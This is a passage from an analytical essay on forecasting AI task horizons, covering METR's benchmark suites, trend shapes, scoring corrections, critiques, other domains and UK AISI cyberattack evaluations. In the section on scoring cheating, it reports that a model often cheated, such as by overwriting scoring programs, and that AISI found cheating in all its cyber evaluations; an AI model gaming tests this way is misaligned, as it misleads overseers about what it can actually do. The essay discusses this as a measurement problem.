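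Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues instead that benchmarks overstate AI's task horizons. He compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside OpenAI, and finds that the benchmark figure is 33 times as long. If that gap were constant, it would amount to about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam thinks it is widening, because the length of task that agents could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, but the tenfold argument doesn't cover a widening gap.

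### What shape the trend has

The simplest view is that horizons will keep growing exponentially, doubling at a constant rate. The long-run trend held through big changes in how companies build AI, from plain text predictors to agents that reason and use tools. When Kwa and colleagues dropped the very short tasks and used only models from 2023 to 2025, horizons grew about 20% faster than the long-run rate, close enough that the new line, extended backwards, agreed with the earlier trend. Growth in computing power is a plausible cause. *METR Time Horizons* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues which found that the computing power used for AI grew three- to fourfold per year, about as fast as horizons did over the long run. If this growth drives horizons, they should keep growing exponentially for as long as companies can afford to increase computing power exponentially.

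Horizons may instead follow a piecewise exponential trend, with a growth rate that occasionally changes. *METR Time Horizons* dates one change to early 2024 and notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast around then. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. This works especially well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

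The pace may have changed again in October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's investigators found Anthropic's internal version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If a similar rule holds for Anthropic's index, gaining points twice as fast should halve the horizon's doubling time.

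A one-time jump in the index brings every later date forward by the same amount, whereas a faster rate brings later dates forward by more and more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after. But Zvi thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR could include, rule out the single jump.

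People also disagree about the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the investigators ruled out faster growth in computing power, and thought that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not sustained it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most convincing. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the faster pace should last only while spending keeps up. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

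If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential and the line on METR's chart curves upwards. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. Ten doublings would then take 23 months, instead of 36 at a constant rate, and the total would never exceed 36 months however many doublings followed. The horizon would therefore become infinite within three years. An infinite horizon means only that the AI's success rate stays above half for tasks of any length. Kwa and colleagues mention that an artificial general intelligence could have one.

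One possible cause is AI that speeds up AI research, and another is that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Cotra's post about her January forecast, gives the example of debugging a single failing test, which takes an hour and is nearly impossible to split between several people. A month-long project is fairly easy to split, and a multi-year project is usually a collection of smaller ones. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on software projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the smaller tasks. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

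Cotra's colleague Tom suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, a team is hardly faster than one person, so the two measures agree. On longer tasks the team's advantage grows, so a steady trend in team time would appear as an accelerating trend in the time one person needs. Cotra thought in early 2026 that AI was just entering this range. If she is right, METR's chart could bend upwards even if underlying progress continues at the same pace.

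Growth could also slow, most obviously if companies run out of money for computing. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

The same post argues that a slowdown would come much sooner, in 2026 or 2027. When companies began large-scale reinforcement learning, it used a small part of their computing budgets, so they could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of the budget and grows tenfold per year while the budget grows 3.5-fold, its share reaches 14% after one year and 41% after two. In the third year it would need more than the whole budget. After that it can grow only as fast as the budget, and the post predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as seven-month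 doubling would have.

A reader claimed in a comment on the post that the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizon, which seemed to have returned to its old slope after o3. Later results make this less convincing. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, compared with about half an hour for the best models of November 2025. METR's software correction and the new suite account for some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

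The argument about computing budgets is sound, but it covers only one source of progress. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses a graph that OpenAI published in November 2026 of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The underlying models began improving again with GPT-5.3 and were far better by GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data. If the graph is right, better underlying models may have become the main source of progress just as the gains from reinforcement learning were due to slow. METR's investigators saw no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the following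 12 months, but said they were not confident about that.

A few recent models are too little data to distinguish these shapes, and whether anyone could detect a bend in the trend in time is a separate problem. The choice of shape still has a large effect on forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi warns that with exponential growth, small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

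### How past extrapolations have fared

Forecasts that extend the long-run trend have so far mostly been too low. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues put the central date for a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. It is too early to score that forecast, but the path it implies can be compared with later results. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about five hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, and five hours is just below the bottom of its very wide confidence interval. The paper's doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 gives nearly eight hours, which is well inside the interval. Kwa and colleagues also wrote that if the recent trend continued, a one-month horizon could come in 2027 or even late 2026.

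Cotra made the same mistake with her median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, although she knew about the faster trend. Even her 80th percentile, about 40 hours, left little room for the recent pace to continue. After Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 96 hours by the end of December, while a doubling time of 207 days gives about 36 hours.

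Her January forecast may still prove more accurate than she feared. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is above her median but within her 80th percentile. Because Todd extrapolated from one measure to another, his estimate is weak evidence of how the models would perform on METR's tasks.

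Greenblatt's forecasts have been both too high and too low. Early in 2025 he saw reasonably compelling arguments that reinforcement learning would bring a jump to an eight-hour horizon by that summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. According to Zvi, he then expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below what METR found at Anthropic.

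How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends on what it is compared with. Its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By November 2026, Zvi considered the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam points to a chart in the original forecast that had AI by then completing software tasks that take people months, and estimates that the chart overstates the length of task AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100.

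Expert judgement has not been obviously better than extrapolating trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The trend since 2023 has held up best. In *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), Malo, Yu and Qiu used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. METR's own figure for models released by the end of 2025 was 131 days, so the early 2026 models fell roughly on the earlier trend line. This is a weak test, because the two fits share most of their data points and the latest points are the least certain. METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, so a sharp acceleration in 2026 might not have shown up at all.

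## How far the result depends on the task suite

A time horizon describes how a model performs on a particular collection of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's suite as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, but nobody has specified that set. METR has published principles for choosing tasks, such as relevance to software and research, but says it has no rigid criteria. Another team using the same method could choose tasks that take humans just as long but are easier or harder for AI, and it would then measure different time horizons.

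METR's revisions of its own suite give some idea of how different that chart could be.

### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, so only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, are unchanged. It generally removed or altered tasks because the instructions were confusing, agents could easily pass by cheating, or the scoring program had errors. For 26 of the altered tasks, METR revised its estimate of how long a human takes.

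The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1.0 to 31 in TH1.1, but the number for which METR had measured human times fell from six to five. Nguyen and Fithian report that only 29% of all tasks in the suite lack a usable measured time, so the guesswork is concentrated among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best models.

METR lists horizons on both suites for seven models:

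| Model | TH1.0 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All but one of the new figures lie within the old 95% confidence intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose old interval began at 4.0 minutes. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because the intervals describe how much a horizon might change if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 170 old tasks are still in the suite in some form.

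Horizon estimates fell for the two oldest models and rose for the five newer ones. That could happen if the revised suite is harder for AI at short task lengths and easier at long ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. The new suite also gives a faster estimate of progress. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the March 2023 GPT-4's on the old suite, but 61 times as long on the new one. The models came out 29 months apart, so horizons doubled every 6.2 months between them according to TH1.0 and every 4.9 months according to TH1.1.

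METR also changed the software that runs the agents, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in Vivaria, and METR suspects that its scaffold suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the two programs gave nearly identical horizons for the three models METR tried. METR concludes that the software explains only a small part of the changes between the suites. Still, two of the five horizons differed by about a third with the tasks and human times held fixed, so a gap of that size between two models on the chart is weak evidence that one is more capable.

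### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how its software applied regularisation, a penalty added to a fit so that it does not follow random noise too closely. The mistake had made METR's success curves too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so most of the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. METR therefore has to extend the curve beyond most of the data to find where it crosses 50%, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length.

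The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress at the recent pace. Changing the tasks had larger effects on several models, but both effects are much smaller than the uncertainty for models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the suite contains both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. If a pupil answers every question on a maths test correctly, the teacher learns that the pupil is good at maths, but not how good. A suite has reached its ceiling when models fail too few of its tasks for METR to put an upper bound on their horizons.

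TH1.0 was close to its ceiling by the end of 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. On TH1.0, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under two hours to 21 hours, with the upper end 4.4 times the central estimate. With the long tasks added in TH1.1, the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

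The improvement lasted only until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5. The interval around the model's estimated 12-hour horizon ran from about five to 66 hours, and its upper end was more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite, which takes people about 30 hours. Lee attributes the wide interval to the model's success on some of the hardest tasks METR had. By Cotra's count, it had failed every attempt at only five of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. METR staff warned people not to read much into the estimate, and Rein wrote that it was "extremely noisy".

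Even 31 long tasks give only a loose estimate of a model's horizon, as a rough calculation shows. A model's repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail, so each task provides about as much information as a single coin toss. If the model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, it could by chance pass anywhere from 32% to 68% of the 31. If its curve is as shallow as the one METR fitted to Opus 4.5 on the old suite, the difference between 50% and 68% corresponds to a horizon about three and a half times as long. METR needs more tasks to narrow this range, because running the model more often on the same ones would hardly help.

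METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's task horizon. No earlier model had clearly reached 16 hours, so the bound is informative, but it doesn't distinguish a horizon of 17 hours from one of 100.

### How cheating is scored

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three figures: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model often cheated, and the result depended on how METR scored those runs. METR got the lowest figure by counting cheating as failure and the highest by giving the model credit for it. It did not consider any of the three figures robust.

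The highest figure is almost 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or over 16 months of progress at the recent pace. A figure above 270 hours is at least nine times the length of the longest task in TH1.1, so it comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the evidence.

How to score cheating depends on what someone wants to know. If they want to know how much work they can hand to the model as it is, cheating should count as failure, because the work hasn't been done. That may be too strict for someone worried about what the model could do for a determined user, since the model might have taken a shortcut on some tasks it could have finished honestly. Giving full credit is too lenient, because overwriting a scoring program doesn't show that the model could have done the task.

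Excluding the runs in which a model cheated would probably overstate its ability. Agents have more reason to cheat on tasks they can't otherwise pass, so the remaining runs would tend to be on easier tasks. It is better to repair the tasks and run the model again, as METR did with some tasks in January, although this takes time and stronger models may find new ways to cheat.

Cheating would matter less if the suite had plenty of difficult tasks. When a model is near the suite's ceiling, a few successes or failures on long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the model cheated in those runs, the result depends mostly on how cheating is scored.

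### Why equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's chart, every doubling takes up the same vertical distance, which makes it natural to think that going from four minutes to eight is as big an improvement as going from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with data on 26 AI models. They began with METR's logistic formula, gave every model's curve the same steepness, and then replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

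logit p(t) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of the AI, β is the shared steepness and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, which is a smooth curve made of several pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All the AI models share the same f, so its shape can be estimated from much more data than one model would provide.

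They also fitted a second statistical model, based on item-response theory. Psychologists developed this theory for exams, where it estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil from who answered what correctly. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, each task has its own difficulty θ:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The AI's chance of success depends on α − βθ. The family effect allows a whole family of tasks, such as crossword puzzles, to be unusually hard for their length, and the task effect allows one puzzle to be harder than the others. Unlike METR's fit, this one also accounts for the fact that repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results.

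To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the statistical models to four groups and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They scored the predictions on 12 measures. Both new statistical models did better on average on all 12 than the straight-line version with shared steepness, which had beaten METR's usual method on all but one. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AI models, the methods give nearly the same curves, so the paper barely changes the estimates for recent models.

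The nearly flat stretch of f between two and 30 minutes matters more, because it changes how much improvement a doubling represents. An AI with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon are almost two doublings apart on METR's chart, but their chances of success differ only slightly at every task length. Elsewhere on the chart, the same distance reflects a much larger improvement. Some of the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian calculate for models in this range fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR had thought it relatively unlikely that separating AI difficulty from human time would make that much difference.

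Nguyen and Fithian don't know why the curve is flat there. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks may be about equally hard for AI, or some other property of those tasks may predict AI success better than the time humans take to do them.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks measure things related to capability, and a steady rise in capability could look like a leap or a plateau on any of them.

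Nguyen and Fithian's ability score α partly meets this demand. Adding one unit to α multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. When they rescaled these scores and plotted them next to METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical, with one explaining 99.6% of the variation in the other. METR's roughly straight line is therefore a good record of steadily rising ability on this suite, even though the minutes and hours on its axis are less trustworthy. The score doesn't settle Lewis's objection, because METR's choice of tasks still determines which abilities count. It also has no natural unit, so it lacks the main appeal of task horizons, which is that they are measured in units anyone can understand.

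Someone using the chart as a warning has more reason to worry about tasks longer than a day, for which the shape of f is unknown. If one-week tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than one-day tasks, a slightly better model could have a horizon five times as long, and the chart would show a leap although ability had grown no faster than before. If difficulty rose steeply after a day, the horizon would seem to stall while ability kept growing. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of AI difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. The plot would show any flat or steep stretch, but only after METR had enough results on long tasks to draw it.

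### Witkin's criticism

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers".

Much of his case against the tasks comes from METR's own paper, which lists five systematic differences between the suite and real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements or open-ended solutions. No task requires the agent to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few penalise the agent for wasting a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake severely, whereas a programmer who deletes a customer's database at work can't start again.

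METR accepts most of this. On its page of current figures, it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work and says that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later research, agents also did substantially worse when METR assessed the work as a whole rather than with an automatic test. Witkin credits METR with being open about these limits but complains that readers ignore them. The many posts that infer the end of office work from the chart support his complaint.

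His criticism of the sample is partly right. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and about half of all attempts failed. As a result, many task lengths depend on two or three people. These people were also not typical programmers, since METR says most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

If METR timed unusually fast people, its recorded times are too short for an average programmer, which would make AI look worse. A model with a one-hour horizon could then do tasks that would take that programmer longer than an hour. METR points to the opposite bias, since its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. Nobody has measured how far these two errors offset each other.

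The small number of people timed has a modest effect on the result. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in every human time, the confidence intervals for model horizons grew by only 14%. Chance in which tasks METR chose adds much more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler's analysis needs independent checking because it is a recent forum post and AI wrote nearly all of the code. foxphilip reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the original authors has answered methodological critics and believes the central findings withstand the criticism.

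Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart. On the same suite, GPT-4 fails most tasks that take people more than a few minutes, while Opus 4.5 passes many that take hours, and no plausible error in the human times could remove that difference. His point about realism is much harder to answer, because timing more people or narrowing the confidence intervals would not make the tasks more like ordinary work.

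### TH2

Kinniment and colleagues added the much longer tasks that TH1.1 lacked, and more open-ended ones, in TH2. Newsroom America reports that the update also includes tasks requiring judgement, on which the models did worse than people.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about one working week. That is roughly 40 hours, longer than any task in TH1.1. METR could not have measured such a horizon on the old suite without extrapolating the curve.

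The result roughly fits the earlier trend. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6. Doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, horizons would have reached about 46 hours by then. From Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they would have reached about 32 hours. This check is loose because an hour on TH2 may not represent the same difficulty as an hour on TH1.1, and because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. But performance evidently did not collapse on tasks just beyond the old ceiling.

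With TH2, METR has mostly solved the shortage of hard tasks, but the human times for those tasks are estimates. Timing four people on each of 20 tasks that take a working month, at 167 hours per attempt, would take more than 13,000 hours of skilled labour. That is over five times as much as METR collected for the whole original suite. About half of the attempts might fail, as they did before, and METR would have to wait months for the rest.

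A horizon of one week on TH2 depends heavily on what METR's estimators think takes a week. Long projects are harder to estimate than short ones, because people can often picture every step of a one-hour task, while a month-long project usually involves problems that nobody foresees. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and if METR's estimators also underestimate, the true horizons are longer than the reported ones. METR can compare estimates with measured times on shorter tasks, but a good match there would not prove that the estimates are equally good for a month of work.

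If every estimate of task length were twice the true time, AI would appear to reach a one-month horizon only 3.6 months early. An error that grows with task length would also distort the doubling time. Long tasks are the most likely to have such errors, and they now have the most influence on the latest models' horizons.

TH2 also provides a rough check on the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in September and the usual pace held, the frontier in June was probably above 20 hours. The estimate of 11.3 hours is about half of that, and the estimate of 71 hours is about three times as much. Differences between the suites could account for either, but they would have to be enormous to make the third estimate, more than 270 hours, believable.

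## Whether the trend holds outside software tasks

METR's tests mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI that let its holder overpower a rival would probably need other abilities too, such as planning a military campaign or running a factory. Researchers have measured horizons in a few other subjects, and in most of them AI has improved about as fast as in software, though sometimes from a much lower starting point. Cyberattack is the measured subject closest to a weapon, and the best models of 2026 have exceeded the earlier trend in it.

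### Horizons on other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) relies almost entirely on scores that other people had published. Many of the benchmarks had no proper human times, so METR had to improvise:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' times, published with the questions |
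| MATH | Competition maths | A METR researcher timing himself |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition maths | The exam's 180 minutes, divided among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | The researcher's usual times on similar problems |
| OSWorld | Using ordinary computer programs | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Records of human attempts |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
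| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance driven, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

Some of these times are little better than guesses. For MATH, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used eight, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on roughly how long such problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. On a few benchmarks, METR also lengthened the times to allow for human failures, so a ten-minute task at which half of people succeed would count as 20 minutes. It doesn't do this on its own suite, which may make its software horizons look a little short by comparison.

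METR fitted the same kind of logistic curve as in its software work where scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels existed, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. But many benchmarks have only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these, METR assumed a steepness (b) of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full fit, and usually within 25%. The error can be much larger when a model's horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the benchmark.

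### Level and pace

The best models of early 2025 had 50% horizons of between 50 and a little over 200 minutes on science questions, competition maths, competitive programming and software tasks. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, so the rapid growth METR measured was not peculiar to the tasks it had picked.

On computer use, where an agent navigates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. A horizon that is 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind the first group. Inaccurate mouse clicks may partly explain the gap, since they were involved in more than 75% of one sample of failures on OSWorld. But agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's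 underlying code instead of looking at the screen.

The horizon for driving grew more slowly, doubling only about every 20 months. METR estimated it from Tesla owners' reports of how far the company's Full Self-Driving software went before a person had to take over. METR assumed a constant hazard, meaning that a takeover was equally likely at every moment, so a car averaging an hour between takeovers has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla may not be typical even of self-driving. METR thought that Waymo, a competitor, was probably far ahead, but METR could not get the necessary data.

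A forecast depends heavily on whether a field has a shorter horizon than software or improves more slowly. Computer use would reach any given horizon about two years after software, but a field that improves as slowly as Tesla's self-driving software would fall further behind every year. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working month would take about two and a half years if the horizon doubled every four months, and more than 12 years if it doubled every 20 months.

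METR found no subject in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is weaker evidence of a general trend than it seems, because the subjects are not a random sample. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy for companies to train models on similar tasks. Researchers may also write more benchmarks for subjects in which they expect progress soon. METR points out that these benchmarks hardly test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Only computer use started from a very short horizon, so the study doesn't show whether models usually catch up or stagnate in subjects where they start out weak.

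### When longer tasks are hardly harder

A horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR left out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Video understanding failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% of questions correctly when the video was under two minutes long and 67% when it lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. If its success kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a question about one scene requires about the same number of steps however long the video is, and a person can skip through the video to find the scene, so this result does not mean the model had a horizon of two working days.

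In this respect, ordinary office work is more like video than software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept only tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, which excluded purely physical work. They had 41 models attempt more than 12,000 examples of these tasks, with five models on each example, and asked experienced workers to rate the results. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The workers also reported how long each task would take a person.

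Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%. That means their task horizon doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than most estimates for software. But the doubling is fast largely because success rates in these data fall slowly as tasks get longer. Making a task ten times as long lowers the chance of success only from 60% to about 53%. Doubling its length lowers the chance by about two percentage points, so a model doubles its horizon when its success rate rises by about two points.

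Mertens and colleagues also fitted METR's data and got a curve four times as steep as their own. If their own curve were that steep, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months instead of 2.7 months. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, at roughly the same pace for short and long tasks. If that continues, models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks in the study by 2030. They consider this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

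The gap between the two curves is hard to explain by subject alone. For computer and mathematical jobs, the curve was barely steeper than average, and in 11 of the 22 occupation groups, the time a task takes a human had no statistically detectable effect on success. Legal work had the lowest success rate, about 50%, but that rate did not fall as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues checked whether errors in the workers' time estimates could have flattened the curve, and found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to do so. Leaving the very short tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope either. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have one right outcome, such as a working program, whereas most office tasks can be done well in many ways.

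The survey's design may also have helped flatten the curve. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model had to answer in at most 700 words. A person doing a week-long job probably spends much of the week finding information and dealing with other people. If the prompt makes that work unnecessary, the model is attempting a shorter task than the one the worker had in mind. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they could not represent work that depends on files, software or repeated exchanges with people.

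If the curve is steep, a whole class of long tasks can go from almost certain failure to almost certain success within a year or two. If it is flat, AI gets somewhat better at everything at once, and rivals have years to notice. METR's steep curve is probably the better guide to an attack on a computer network, because such an attack has a definite outcome.

### Cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, publishes the most detailed horizons for cyberattack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons, and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language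 models read and write) per task so that results from different years are comparable. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software had doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period, so cyber and general software skills seem to have been growing at nearly the same pace.

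Two models then did much better than either estimate implied. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the last one too once AISI removed the token limit. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, it would not have reached eight hours until about August 2027. Six tasks are far too few to measure the two models' horizons, and the longest task in the suite takes a person just 12 hours. AISI said it could not tell whether the results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. No title in its list of publications, which runs to 26 October 2026, indicates a newer estimate of the cyber horizon.

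The token limit probably makes the trend look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit lowers the newest models' measured horizons most. Without a limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI later found that raising such limits changes "how fast the frontier appears to move". In another study, it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and cheating could distort these horizons as it distorted METR's.

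AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack. It has too few ranges to estimate a horizon, but they are closer to a real operation than the short tasks. The first range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and the model starts with access to part of the network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's comment that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

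AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. He adds that a successful run typically cost $429 with the first model and $168 with the second.

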